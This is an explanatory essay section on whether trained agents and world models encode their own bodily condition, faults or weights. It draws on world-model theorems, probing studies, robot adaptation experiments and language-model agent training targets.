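Still, having to adapt to changes in its own body may give an agent a reason that achieving many goals can't provide to represent its weaknesses as facts about itself. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to change requires strictly more knowledge than achieving many goals, because transition probabilities alone often don't show which of two variables that change together is the cause. The robot that drops shiny parts is a similar case, since it matters whether its model attributes the drops to the camera or the parts only if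 something changes, such as the camera being repaired. That an agent would have this reason is an inference from the theorem, and it assumes that the robot is told about the repair.

### What "contains a world model" means

These theorems concern what someone could calculate from a network's choices, not what is inside the network. Richens and colleagues say their result shows that a world model is encoded in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. They make no deeper claim about what the agent knows.

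A table listing the robot's first action for every goal would satisfy the theorem. The engineer could calculate the 30% break rate from it, although no entry would contain that number. The table would be too large to store, since the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, according to Cifuentes, and still exponentially if each goal has only two alternatives. A real agent must therefore produce its choices from something more compact, which could be a set of transition probabilities or a collection of rules that happen to work for the goals it faces.

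Richens and colleagues argue that Conant and Ashby's 1970 good regulator theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, the best controller always responds to the same state in the same way. The theorem is often taken to prove that anything able to control a system must be a model of it, but a controller that took the same action in every state would satisfy its conclusion while containing no information about the system. The theorem by Richens and colleagues avoids this problem because it recovers the actual transition probabilities.

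The procedure recovers the probabilities of the real environment, which may differ from what the agent believes them to be. An agent with an accurate model might fail the competence test because it makes planning mistakes, and the procedure would then underestimate what the agent had learned. Richens and colleagues show that the same procedure recovers the agent's own model if we assume that the agent acts almost optimally according to that model. But this presupposes that the agent has a model.

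The theorems also don't show which part of an agent holds the information. Even if a planner like MuZero were competent at many goals involving its arm, its value and policy heads might account for damage that its dynamics function left out. But MuZero is trained for a single reward in each game, so the theorem of Richens and colleagues doesn't apply to it.

The experimenter also chooses the variables. The robot's choices may reveal how often the variable called "arm" changes from intact to damaged without showing that the robot distinguishes its own arm from a clamp on the bench that breaks at the same rate. Richens and colleagues argue that a capable agent's activations must encode a world model, because the policy is calculated from them. But their theorem doesn't specify the form of the encoding, so finding it would require examining the network.

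## What do trained networks turn out to encode about the agent's condition?

To look for a variable inside a network, researchers usually train a *probe*, a small model that predicts the variable from the network's activations. If the probe predicts accurately on cases outside its training data, the activations contain information about the variable. Training a probe requires the variable's true value, which a simulator can supply. A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information, or that it represents the variable as a fact about the agent.

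### What value training puts into memory

An agent that sees only part of the state has to rely on its history of observations and actions. The *belief*, the probability of each possible state given that history, contains everything in the history that matters for value. Calculating it exactly requires the environment's rules, which a learning agent doesn't have. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) tested whether a network would still learn to track the belief when trained only to estimate the value of each action. They used recurrent networks, which keep a vector called the *hidden state* and update it after every action and observation.

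In the T-Maze environment, the agent walks down a corridor of 50 or 100 squares to a crossroads, where a treasure worth 4 lies either up or down. Only the first observation reveals which, so the agent has to remember it. In a harder version, 30% of its moves go in a random direction. In Mountain Hike, the agent tries to reach a summit using only a noisy reading of its altitude. In a varying version, it starts facing north, south, east or west at random and can't observe which.

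Lambrechts and colleagues measured the *mutual information* between the hidden state and the belief, which is the number of bits that one reveals about the other. They estimated it by training another network to maximize a lower bound on it. Across five recurrent network designs, with four training runs each, the mutual information and the agent's return rose together during training. Their linear correlation ranged from 0.53 to 0.82, depending on the environment. In the 50-square maze, no network with less than 5 bits of mutual information achieved the maximum return, and the best ones had about 6.5 bits.

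Most of those bits describe the agent itself. The maze has 102 possible states, from 51 agent positions and two treasure locations. If the agent spends equal time in each state, the full state carries 6.67 bits, one of which gives the treasure's location. A hidden state with 6.5 bits must therefore contain at least 5.5 bits about the agent's position. The agent hardly needs its exact position to act well, because the best move is the same all along the corridor. It needs the position to predict value, since with a discount of 0.98 the treasure is worth about 1.5 from fifty steps away and 3.3 from ten. Lambrechts and colleagues note that a value function generally requires a richer summary of the history than the best policy does.

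To test what happens to useless information, the experiments included variables that drifted at random and had no effect on the task. During training, the hidden state gained information about the relevant variables and lost information about the useless ones, and both trends continued long after the agent had learned the best policy. Value equivalence permits a model to drop such variables, but these networks, which had no separate world model, only partly discarded them. With four useless variables, the hidden state still contained more bits about them than about the maze, because four random drifts contain much more information than a position in a corridor.

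Of these variables, the unknown orientation in the varying Mountain Hike is the most like a hidden fault. No observation shows it, and it changes what every action does, since a step forward leads north in one episode and west in another. The agent can infer it only from how its altitude changes as it moves. Returns rose sharply as the mutual information went from 2.5 to 4.5 bits. But Lambrechts and colleagues measured information about position and orientation together, so the result doesn't show how much of that information concerned orientation.

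### How many variables one reward can install

A single reward may not be enough to make a model keep several facts apart. In *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, Vakalis (2026) tested this with a Dreamer-like world model that learned both to reconstruct images and to predict values. The task state consisted of four slowly changing quantities, which the images showed alongside a much more conspicuous distractor. A linear probe could recover the four quantities from the images with an R² of about 0.85, so the information was available. R² is the share of a quantity's variance that the probe's predictions account for, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

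Vakalis first trained a model on one value target, a fixed weighted sum of the four quantities. A probe recovered that sum from the model with an R² of 0.49, but recovered the full task state with an R² of only 0.10. When the target consisted of all four quantities, the R² for the full task state was 0.765. Because the two models also encoded and predicted their targets differently, Vakalis ran a cleaner comparison that used the same value head throughout and varied only the number of independent targets (targets that aren't weighted sums of one another).

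| Independent value targets | Directions installed | R² for the full task state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.110 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.272 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.469 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.545 |

A *direction* is one of the four quantities. It counts as installed if a probe recovers it clearly better from a model trained with the value targets than from one trained without them. The figures are averages over three training runs. In a parallel experiment with a separate prediction head, giving one target more weight in the loss still installed only one direction.

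Suppose that, for the assembly robot, a worn gripper and a low battery each lower the value from 10 to 7. Training on a single value target pushes the model to represent the loss of 3, but not which problem caused it. If the robot can choose between recharging and fitting a new gripper, planning requires the model to distinguish the two problems, because recharging restores the value only when the battery is low. Vakalis's targets were linear and didn't depend on actions, and Vakalis points out that a nonlinear reward can constrain several directions at once. A real planner trained on one reward may therefore encode more than one fact about its condition.

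Vakalis divides the question of what a model represents into three parts. *Reachability* is whether any training signal could identify a variable. *Admission* is whether a probe can recover the variable from the trained model's state. *Assignment* is which signal the model relies on when several could supply the variable.

Models can learn some variables without rewards. When all four quantities were visible in every frame, a model trained with reconstruction alone encoded all of them, and adding a value target contributed none. In another environment, a hidden constant affected how the environment responded to actions, as friction does, but was not visible in any single frame. A model trained without rewards learned that constant too, but the probe could no longer recover it when Vakalis hid the actions.

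However, a model can fail to encode a variable even when its observations contain enough information to estimate it. In one environment, a hidden constant determined how closely each value of a signal resembled the one before. A simple statistical method could estimate it from pairs of successive frames with an R² of 0.81. Vakalis trained five models to predict the next piece of the observation, and probes found no trace of the constant in any of them. Knowing it would have improved the loss by only about 0.3%. When Vakalis added a head trained to predict the constant, a probe recovered it with an R² of 0.78 in one run. In another run, the model memorised its training episodes until Vakalis increased the weight on the new head tenfold. Vakalis describes this part of the work as exploratory, and a failed linear probe doesn't prove that the information is absent. Still, the results suggest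 that a model could miss a slightly stiff joint even if the recordings contained enough data to detect it.

When a variable has two sources, a model may rely on only one of them. Vakalis built an environment in which a constant was visible directly in the frames and could also be inferred from the response to actions. Models could learn the constant from either source alone, but every model given both relied on the frames, even when losing the other source would have raised the training loss more. Likewise, if the robot's bench had a warning light for arm damage, its model might learn to track the light instead of the arm's movements. If the bulb then burned out, the model would lose track of the damage, although the arm's movements would still reveal it. Chance can also affect whether a model learns the constant. In a borderline case, models learned it in 9 of 20 training runs with the same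 set-up.

### Controllers that work out which body they have

The hidden constants in Vakalis's experiments belong to the environment, not to an agent's hardware. The closest evidence about hardware comes from robots trained in simulation on many different bodies. Most of these systems are policies that turn a history into actions, not world models, but their training also depends on reward.

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), researchers trained a recurrent policy in simulation while varying the simulated physics over wide ranges. The policy did not receive the physical constants as input. The researchers then trained probes to judge from the policy's memory whether the cube's size, its mass, gravity, and the length of a simulation step were each above or below average. None of these four constants describes the hand. The probes started near chance, and within about ten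 seconds of simulated time some, including the one for cube size, were more than 80% accurate. The probe for mass reached only 50–60%. A policy for turning a plain block stored more about mass, possibly because it tossed the block and had to control how hard.

The evidence about the hand's own condition is behavioural. The researchers ran 10,000 simulated trials in which the policy had to flip the cube 50 times, and in some they disabled a random joint after the tenth flip. The chance of failure jumped, then gradually fell as the policy adjusted, but it stayed slightly above the level for hands with a joint disabled from the start. Those hands never did as well as intact ones. The policy's weights didn't change, so its memory must have contained something about the disabled joint. This could have been information that a particular joint was stuck, or only a habit of relying on the other fingers.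 The probes didn't cover joints, so they can't distinguish these possibilities.

*RMA* (2021), short for rapid motor adaptation, is a well-known method for legged robots that deliberately encodes only how the robot should change its behaviour, not the conditions that require the change. In simulation, an encoder receives a list of physical conditions. The survey *Reinforcement Learning For Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2024) describes this list as 17 numbers, including motor strength, friction and local terrain height, which the encoder compresses to eight. The walking policy takes these eight numbers as input. A real robot has no access to the original list, so a second network estimates the eight numbers from recent states and actions. If weak motors and a slippery floor called for the same change, the eight numbers would not need to differ, even though only the motor weakness is a fact about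 the robot. A value-equivalent model loses the same kind of detail when it represents damage only as a low payoff.

Designers can train a network to encode the body's properties by giving it the true measurements as targets. *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) describes a module trained on the simulator's true values to estimate the properties of each joint and the mass of the robot's trunk from recorded movement. It can instead estimate a learned code. Designers can also give the model a description of the body, as *Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) does at every step. The model's recurrent state forms separate clusters for different robots, while another part of its state drops the robot's identity and retains its current speed. This shows where the model keeps information about the body, but not that it could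 have inferred that information without the description.

Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025), in *LocoFormer*, withheld the description and relied on memory. They trained one policy on randomly generated two-legged, four-legged and wheeled robots, varying their joints, masses, motor gains and other properties. A transformer gave the policy several seconds of memory, far more than the few hundred milliseconds usual for walking controllers. They then tested it on ten commercial and research robots that it hadn't trained on. They scored it on each robot by the average distance covered towards a goal over 1,000 simulations, rescaled to between 0 and 1.

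| Controller | Average over ten robots | TRON1, a biped without ankles |
|---|---|---|
| LocoFormer, immediately | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| LocoFormer, after five seconds of practice | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Given the robot's geometry, short memory | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| Simpler recurrent network, no description | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Policy trained on the target robot itself | 0.99 | 1.00 |

On TRON1, knowing the robot's geometry helped a controller much less than having time to find out how the robot moved. The comparison doesn't isolate the cause, because the controller given the geometry also had less memory, and geometry leaves out properties such as mass.

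Liu and colleagues also demonstrated the policy on damaged robots, using the same weights for all of them. When they locked a four-legged robot's knee, it learned to walk on the other three legs, which was not part of its training. When they locked a robot's wheels, it switched to walking. These are demonstrations by Skild AI, the company that built the system, rather than measured success rates, so they show that adaptation is possible but not how often it works.

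Liu and colleagues plotted the average output of one transformer layer while the policy controlled four types of humanoid. The outputs were similar during the first second but had separated into distinct clusters by five seconds. The policy had therefore acquired information that distinguishes the bodies without being given a description of them. But different bodies also move differently, so the clusters might reflect gait rather than hardware. A stronger test would decode a specific fault, such as a locked knee, then edit the activations to represent a healthy knee and check whether the robot starts to put weight on that leg again.

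### Why the training target matters when capacity is short

The training target matters most when a network can't store everything. Suppose the assembly robot's model can remember only one yes-or-no fact from one step to the next, either whether the lamp is on, which is equally likely either way, or whether the arm is damaged, which is true 5% of the time. Both facts persist between steps. Remembering the lamp reduces prediction error by one bit per step, while remembering the arm reduces it by only 0.29 bits, so maximum likelihood favours the lamp. But the lamp has no effect on value, which is 10 with a sound arm and 0 with a damaged one. Training on value therefore favours remembering the arm, because a model that can't tell whether the arm is damaged does best by always predicting 9.5, with an average squared error of 4.75.

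In their comparison with maximum likelihood, Grimm and colleagues limited the models' capacity by requiring every prediction to pass through a fixed number of values, fewer than the number of states. The value-equivalent models led to better policies than the maximum-likelihood models, both when they had to match the true values of randomly generated policies and when they had to match functions the agent itself could represent, including random neural networks in the pole-balancing task. Grimm and colleagues measured how good the policies were but did not examine which variables the models had kept.

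Reconstructing observations has the same weakness as maximum likelihood in this example. In Vakalis's experiments, the conspicuous distractor filled the part of the state that the probe examined, and the task state appeared there only when a prediction head had to read from that part. When capacity isn't short, reconstruction has the advantage of capturing a visible body whether or not the current reward depends on it. For example, it would retain the charge shown on the robot's backup battery, which value training would tend to drop.

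Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, separated the size of a model's errors from their location. In their small grid world, an agent fetches a key, opens a door and walks to a goal. Six of the state's twelve numbers are distractors. The other six are the agent's two coordinates, the key's two coordinates, whether the agent is carrying the key and whether the door is open. To find how much each number mattered, they changed one at a time and recorded how much the optimal value changed. The agent's coordinates and the carrying flag accounted for 65% of the total change, so most of what a planner needs to know in this world concerns the agent.

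They then built 48 models by adding noise to the true dynamics, and trained seven more as neural networks. Two of the noisy models had total errors of 0.151 and 0.152, but a planner succeeded 97% of the time with the one whose noise fell only on distractors and 37% with the one that made large errors on the relevant numbers. Across all 55 models, the rank correlation between total error and success was −0.25, compared with −0.84 for error on the relevant numbers alone. Most of this pattern comes from the noisy models, and neither measure ranked the seven trained networks reliably.

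A separate network, trained only on 12,000 random moves, failed to track whether the agent was carrying the key because the agent seldom picked it up in those moves. Just after a pickup, the network predicted a carrying flag of 0.19 when the true value was 1. The planner treated any value below 0.5 as not carrying, so it predicted that the door would stay shut, and the agent never reached the goal. This happened even though the flag was visible at every step and the network's average error on it was small. A model could miss a rare change in a robot's arm in the same way, even with a clear view of the arm.

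Removing the distractors from the training loss didn't help. Of the seven networks, the one trained this way had the lowest error on the relevant numbers but succeeded only 4% of the time, because its simulated states drifted away from the ones in its training data. Leaving out an irrelevant variable is safe in theory, but a network that receives its own predictions as inputs may perform worse when they stop resembling real states. Relevance also depended on the task. Errors in predicting a colour bit were harmless until Wang, Fan and Huang made the bit determine which of two goals was safe. Success with a model that mispredicted it then fell from 97% to 82%. Similarly, a fact about the agent that is irrelevant to one task could become important in the next.

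Checking a model for such gaps requires intervention as well as observation. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* proposes comparing the predicted and real effects of alternative actions, and measuring how far a planner can exploit a model's errors. Its survey found that recent work on generative world models rarely includes either test. In its framework, a model's inputs can include a description of the body, along with instructions and the camera's viewpoint. Testing whether a model detects damage would require withholding the body description, locking a joint on the real robot, and comparing the model's predictions with what the robot then does.

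### Training targets for language-model agents

A similar choice of training target arises with language-model agents. Their world models are usually trained to predict the text that the environment returns after each action. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (Cai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaces this target with one based on what the agent needs to know. At each state, the agent writes down three beliefs about the environment and three questions whose answers could change its next action. A search then finds relevant recorded transitions, and a larger language model uses them to write a text that corrects the beliefs and answers the questions where it can. The agent trains on that text before it learns the task by imitation and reinforcement learning.

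On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, an agent with 1.5 billion parameters succeeded 74.0% of the time without world-model training, 76.8% after training on next observations, and 83.1% after training on the new targets. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the figures were 59.4%, 67.2% and 73.4%. A model with 7 billion parameters showed the same order with smaller differences. The gain may not come entirely from the choice of topic, because a larger model wrote the new targets, whereas the next-observation training on ALFWorld used the environment's own text.

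In this method, the agent's knowledge gaps determine what the training text covers, but the text describes the environment. If training works, it closes those gaps. So Cai and colleagues use the agent's weaknesses to guide training without making the agent represent them.

Predicting observations can still support good decisions if another network judges the predictions. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, judging the predicted results of several candidate actions at each step raised success on ALFWorld from 63.5% to 87.5%, with a similar amount of experience. On ScienceWorld, a harder set of text tasks, success rose from 39.3% to 52.9%. On ALFWorld, the world model predicted the next observation exactly 99.7% of the time when it followed from what the agent had already seen, but only 26% of the time when it revealed new objects. A hidden fault would be more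 like the new objects, because the agent's earlier observations may give no sign of it.

### Bodies, hidden faults and weights

These findings suggest what the assembly robot's model would store under each kind of training target. The entries below are inferences, since no single experiment compared all the targets.

| Training target | Arm in view of the camera | Hidden fault in a joint | The network's own weights |
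|---|---|---|---|
| Value for one reward | If damage affects reward in the data | Perhaps, but merged with other causes of low reward | Only through their effect on reward |
| Values for many different rewards | More likely, and in more detail | More likely to separate it from other causes | Only through their effect on rewards |
| Next observation | Usually, unless something more conspicuous uses up the capacity | If it changes later observations enough | Only through their effect on observations |
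| True measurements of the body | Yes, if the designer includes it | Yes, for the faults the designer includes | Only if the designer includes them |
| Text written to answer the agent's questions | If the agent asks about it | If the agent asks and the recordings contain the answer | Only if the agent asks and the recordings contain the answer |

The evidence that trained networks encode the agent's condition is strongest for its position and for differences between bodies. It is weaker for specific faults, where it comes mainly from robots that adapt after damage. None of these results shows that a network represents its own weights or how learning changes them. The hidden constants that Vakalis calls parameters are properties of a simulated environment, not network weights. When the robot hand and LocoFormer adapted, their activations changed but their weights stayed fixed. Lambrechts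 and colleagues compared networks at many points in training, but they looked for information about the task's variables, not about the training.

It is also harder to probe whether a network represents the condition of its weights than the condition of its body. Changes to the weights tend to change the network's activations directly, so a probe could detect corruption that the network doesn't represent. A better test would be whether the network's predictions account for the corruption.

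Suppose the assembly robot rushes half the time, so a sound arm is worth 2.73 to it. Tonight a learning update will make it always work carefully, after which a sound arm will be worth 10. The engineer could give the model a record of past updates and their effects, describe tonight's update, and have it predict the value of a sound arm tomorrow morning. A model that represents the update's effect on the robot should predict 10 before the robot's behaviour has changed, whereas one that learns only from recorded rewards would predict 2.73 and correct its estimate only after the new behaviour appeared in the recordings.
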